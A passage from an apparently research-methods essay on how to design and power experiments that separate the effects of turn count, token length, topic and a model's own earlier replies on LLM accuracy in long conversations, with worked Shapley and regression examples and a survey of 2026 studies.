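| Own replies in a single message | Quoting puts them in the user's message | A separate comparison of quoted texts |
| Long own replies in 40 turns of 200 tokens | A reply has only 160 tokens | Short answers throughout, or 40 turns of 800 tokens |
| Neutral text on a near subject | Related text may help or mislead | Related passages that answer none of the questions |

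The role tokens are the easiest problem to fix. If a template adds five tokens to each message, 4 turns add 40 tokens and 40 turns add 400, a difference of 4.5% of an 8,000-token history. Adding 360 tokens of neutral text to the opening instructions of the 4-turn version makes the totals equal, but then the words differ. If the result is the same with and without the added text, the extra role tokens don't matter.

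A more serious problem is that a single-message version of the history has to quote the old replies, and how it attributes them can matter as much as their text. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), a study of moral reasoning, GPT-4o committed to a position in 90% of cases when the prompt presented it as the model's own past judgment, but in 29% when it was presented as a third party's suggestion. The figures for DeepSeek-V3.2 were 80% and 36%. The effect was much weaker in the five newer models, so the problem may be shrinking.

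*RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark of long real conversations, found that changing only the heading above quoted memories altered the models' use of them by 10 to 14 points. The quoted comparison should therefore put the same neutral heading over the model's own replies, another model's replies and the neutral text. It can then show whether the content of the replies matters inside a user message, but not what effect the same replies would have as separate turns.

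Short turns restrict what the replies can contain. A 160-token answer can hold a fact or a small database query, but not a long program. If the experimenter used long programs in the 4-turn version and one-line answers in the 40-turn version, the kind of reply would change with the number of turns. Using short answers in every version avoids this, but the results then apply only to conversations with short answers. A second set of histories could use 32,000 tokens, which gives each of the 40 turns 800 tokens, enough for real programs.

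The grouped replies in the 4-turn version are also slightly artificial, because the model wrote the answers one at a time and the experimenter joined them. Having the model answer ten questions at once would be more natural but would change its wording, so both methods are worth trying on a subset.

Neutral text makes the conversation incoherent because the assistant seems to ignore the user. GPT-5.2 apologized for this incoherence in Huang and colleagues' length control. A loss in these cells could come from the incoherence, so the experiment needs at least two kinds of neutral text, such as encyclopedia passages and plain acknowledgements.

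### Effects that depend on the order

Take two of the causes, length and own replies. The scores below are invented.

| | Neutral text | Own replies |
|---|---|---|
| Short history | 90% | 80% |
| Long history | 86% | 62% |

Length alone lowers the score by 4 points, and the model's own replies alone lower it by 10. If the two effects added up, the score with both would be 76%. It is 62%, and the additional 14-point drop is the interaction.

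The harm from length now depends on when the experimenter adds it. Adding length first lowers the score by 4 points, from 90% to 86%, but adding it last lowers the score by 18, from 80% to 62%. Adding the model's own replies lowers the score by 10 points if they come first and 24 if they come last.

| | Added first | Added last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 4 | 18 | 11 |
| Own replies | 10 | 24 | 17 |
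| Sum | 14 | 42 | 28 |

Only the averages add up to the 28 points lost. An ablation of the full conversation removes one cause and leaves the other in place, so it measures each cause as if it had been added last. The losses measured by two such ablations would add up to 42 points, more than the total loss.

The sum can also be too small. Suppose instead that length alone lowers the score to 66%, own replies alone lower it to 66%, and both together lower it to 62%. Removing either one regains only 4 points, because the other alone still lowers the score to 66%. The two ablations would then account for only 8 of the 28 points lost, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that some unknown cause was responsible for the rest.

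The same problem arises in bank forecasting, where analysts explain why two runs of a model differ by replacing the inputs one at a time. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) describes the solution used in the table, averaging each input's contribution over all possible orders. This average is called the Shapley value and comes from a rule for dividing gains among the players in a game. Four causes with two levels each can be changed in 24 orders, but the calculation needs only 16 combinations because many orders share them. The result cannot be exact if some of those combinations cannot be built.

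*More Is Not Always Better* (2026) did the full calculation for five components of an AI agent's setup, using all 32 combinations. It found 183 violations of diminishing returns, cases in which a component contributed more when others were already present. The pattern of interference also reversed between a model with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, so the way the loss divides among causes in one model may not hold in another.

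A Shapley value also does not predict how much a remedy will achieve. In the first invented example, length gets 11 points, but shortening the full conversation would regain 18, which is the figure a developer needs when choosing what to fix.

Shares can exceed 100% for a different reason, when one factor reduces the decline. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) replaced the earlier replies with physicians' answers and attributed the remaining decline to harder follow-up questions, which accounted for between 86% and 164% of the total decline in most models. If a score falls by 10 points with the model's own replies and by 12 with the physicians' answers, difficulty accounts for 120% of the decline and the model's own replies for −20%, because they reduced the decline by 2 points.

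### Analyzing the scores

Every scored question should appear in every combination, so that differences in difficulty cancel out. For the two causes in the invented example, a suitable model of the results is

log odds of a correct answer = *β*₀ + *β*₁*L* + *β*₂*O* + *β*₃*LO* + item + model

*L* is 1 for a long history and 0 for a short one, and *O* is 1 for own replies and 0 for neutral text. The item term allows some questions to be harder than others, and the model term allows some language models to score higher than others. If we ignore those two terms, the invented scores give *β*₁ = −0.38 for length, *β*₂ = −0.81 for own replies and *β*₃ = −0.51 for the interaction. If *β*₃ were zero, the predicted score for a long history of own replies would be 73% instead of 62%. The interaction in this example therefore appears in odds as well as in percentage points, which is not true of every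 dataset.

The full experiment adds terms for turn count, topical distance and each pair of causes. It also needs a term for the history. If all the questions followed the same forty pairs, one odd pair could affect every score, so the experimenter should draw each history from a large collection.

The analysis should let the effects of the four causes vary by language model, because Li and colleagues found that removing old replies helped four models and hurt DeepSeek V3.2. A single term for each model would not allow for this variation. With only a handful of models, separate results for each one are easier to trust than an average.

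*Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (Wei-Jung Huang, 2026) applies such an analysis to a different question, whether written guidance helps models with data tasks. It crosses two parts of the guidance, worked examples and reference notes, on 56 tasks and nine model configurations. A control replaces the guidance with instructions about office supplies, in the same format and within 1% of its token count. The pass rate was 67.5% with the guidance, 66.9% with the office-supply instructions and 68.3% with neither.

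Huang ran every combination three times, and all three runs agreed in 93.4% of cases. Huang then used the majority result so that repeated runs wouldn't count as independent evidence. An experiment on reliability should keep the individual runs, since their disagreement is part of what it measures.

Regenerating the last answer from the same history measures how random that answer is, while generating a new history measures how much the outcome depends on what the model happened to write earlier. The experimenter can estimate both by generating two histories for each question and two answers for each history. The repeated answers also serve as an unedited replay.

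### How many questions it takes

In a paired comparison, only discordant pairs are informative, meaning questions that the model answers correctly in one condition but not the other. Suppose the model answers 8% of questions correctly only with the short history and 4% only with the long one. Then 12% of the pairs are discordant, and accuracy is 4 points lower with the long history.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *δ* at the 5% significance level, when a share *d* of the pairs is discordant, the experimenter needs about

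*n* = [1.96√*d* + 0.84√(*d* − *δ*²)]² / *δ*²

With *d* = 0.12 and *δ* = 0.04, the formula gives (0.679 + 0.289)² / 0.0016, or about 590 questions. The model would succeed on about 47 of them only with the short history and on about 24 only with the long one. Using different questions in each condition would take about 1,030 questions per condition if the success rates were 90% and 86%.

| Difference | Discordant pairs | Questions needed |
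|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 27% | 210 |
| 4 points | 12% | 590 |
| 4 points | 20% | 980 |
| 4 points | 27% | 1,320 |
| 2 points | 12% | 2,350 |

The 12% assumption may be too low for comparisons that change the replies. When Li and colleagues replaced the old replies, the outcome changed in 26% of the pass-or-fail conversations. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, 39 of 144 pairs (27%) were discordant. At that rate, the experiment would need about 1,300 questions to detect a 4-point difference.

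The same study tested Llama-4 Scout on 48 tasks, which were too few for a conclusive result. The model solved six of them only without its earlier replies and one only with them. If those rates are typical, an experiment would need about 100 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

An interaction is the difference between two differences, so it is noisier than either. If the two differences vary independently, detecting a 4-point interaction takes about twice as many questions as detecting a 4-point difference. That means roughly 1,200 questions for the interaction, even in the favorable case. The 14-point interaction in the invented example would take only 100 to 200.

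Cost limits this design because 590 questions, 24 combinations and four answers per question in each combination require 56,640 answers per language model. The histories average 20,000 tokens, so each model would process more than 1.1 billion input tokens before any savings from reusing shared text. Testing four causes and six pairs of causes also gives ten chances of a false alarm, so the experimenter should choose the few comparisons that matter most before running the experiment.

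### What existing studies have combined

The table sorts some existing experiments by how they treated each cause. "Mixed" means the cause changed along with another one, and "none" means the experiment had no earlier replies.

| Study | Token count | Turn count | Subject or content | Assistant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu | Varied | Fixed | Varied | None |
| *MT-PingEval* | Varied | Varied | Fixed | Mixed |
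| Li and colleagues | Varied | Fixed | Fixed | Varied |
| Sinha and colleagues | Mixed | Varied | Fixed | Varied |
| *Is Length Really A Liability?* | Mixed | Varied | Varied | Mixed |
| Chen and colleagues | Mixed | Varied | Varied | Mixed |
| Khraishi and colleagues | Mixed | Fixed | Fixed | Varied |
| *Contagious Fingerprints* | Mixed | Varied | Varied | Varied |
| No study found | Varied | Varied | Varied | Varied |

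Of these studies, only *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) varies three of the causes. It measures a model's style, which can change without the model making more mistakes, and does not score whether the answers are correct.

Even the pairs have gaps.

| Pair of causes | Closest experiment | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens and turns | *MT-PingEval* | The limits are maximums, and the models may use less |
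| Tokens and content | Liu | Conversation turns, and harmless text at several distances |
| Tokens and assistant text | Li and colleagues | Own replies at the short length |
| Turns and content | *Is Length Really A Liability?* | A fixed token count |
| Turns and assistant text | Sinha and colleagues | Replies that the model wrote itself |
| Content and assistant text | *Contagious Fingerprints* | A score for correctness |

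Li and colleagues tested long replies from the model itself, long neutral text and short neutral text. They did not test short replies from the model, so their data cannot show whether a model's own replies do more harm in a longer context. That condition would be hard to create because the model's replies would have to be one word long. Summaries of the replies come closest, but they change the content.

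Chen and colleagues' experiment comes closest to a crossed design with correct answers as the outcome. A rejected proposal lowered accuracy by about as many points in one message as over several turns, so these two factors hardly interacted when measured in points. But moving from one message to several turns also changed disclosure, tokens and replies.

Some studies of longer conversations use a statistical control instead of an experimental one. *DelusionEval* (2026), which measures chatbot behavior linked to delusions, varies how many earlier messages the model receives. It uses a regression to separate the effect of that number from the effect of how often the earlier replies showed the same behavior. This can work only to the extent that the two vary separately in the recorded conversations, and something else in those conversations could influence both.

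*ComplexIF* (2026), which tests whether models can follow several instructions at once, found no effect of conversation length between 4 and 10 user turns. The success rate changed by +0.53 points per turn, with a standard error of 0.46, so a loss of more than about two points over the six extra turns is unlikely on this benchmark. However, the first instruction of every task is as old as the conversation, so the study cannot fully separate the age of an instruction from the number of turns.

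Changing everything together produces the largest effects. In the second experiment of *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, models kept track of budgets, stock and similar records for 100 turns. With the full history, accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within 20 turns, although the questions did not get harder. When a program replaced the history with a correct summary of the current state, accuracy was 52 to 59 percentage points higher. The summary shortened the context, removed the old replies and supplied the right values, so the paper describes this as a test of a remedy, not a cause.

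A smaller experiment could fill several of the gaps. It would keep the history at 8,000 tokens and cross three factors: 4 or 40 turns, a near or far subject, and the model's own replies or neutral text. The question–answer pairs can supply all eight combinations. With 1,320 questions and two answers per question in each combination, the experiment would require 21,120 answers per language model.
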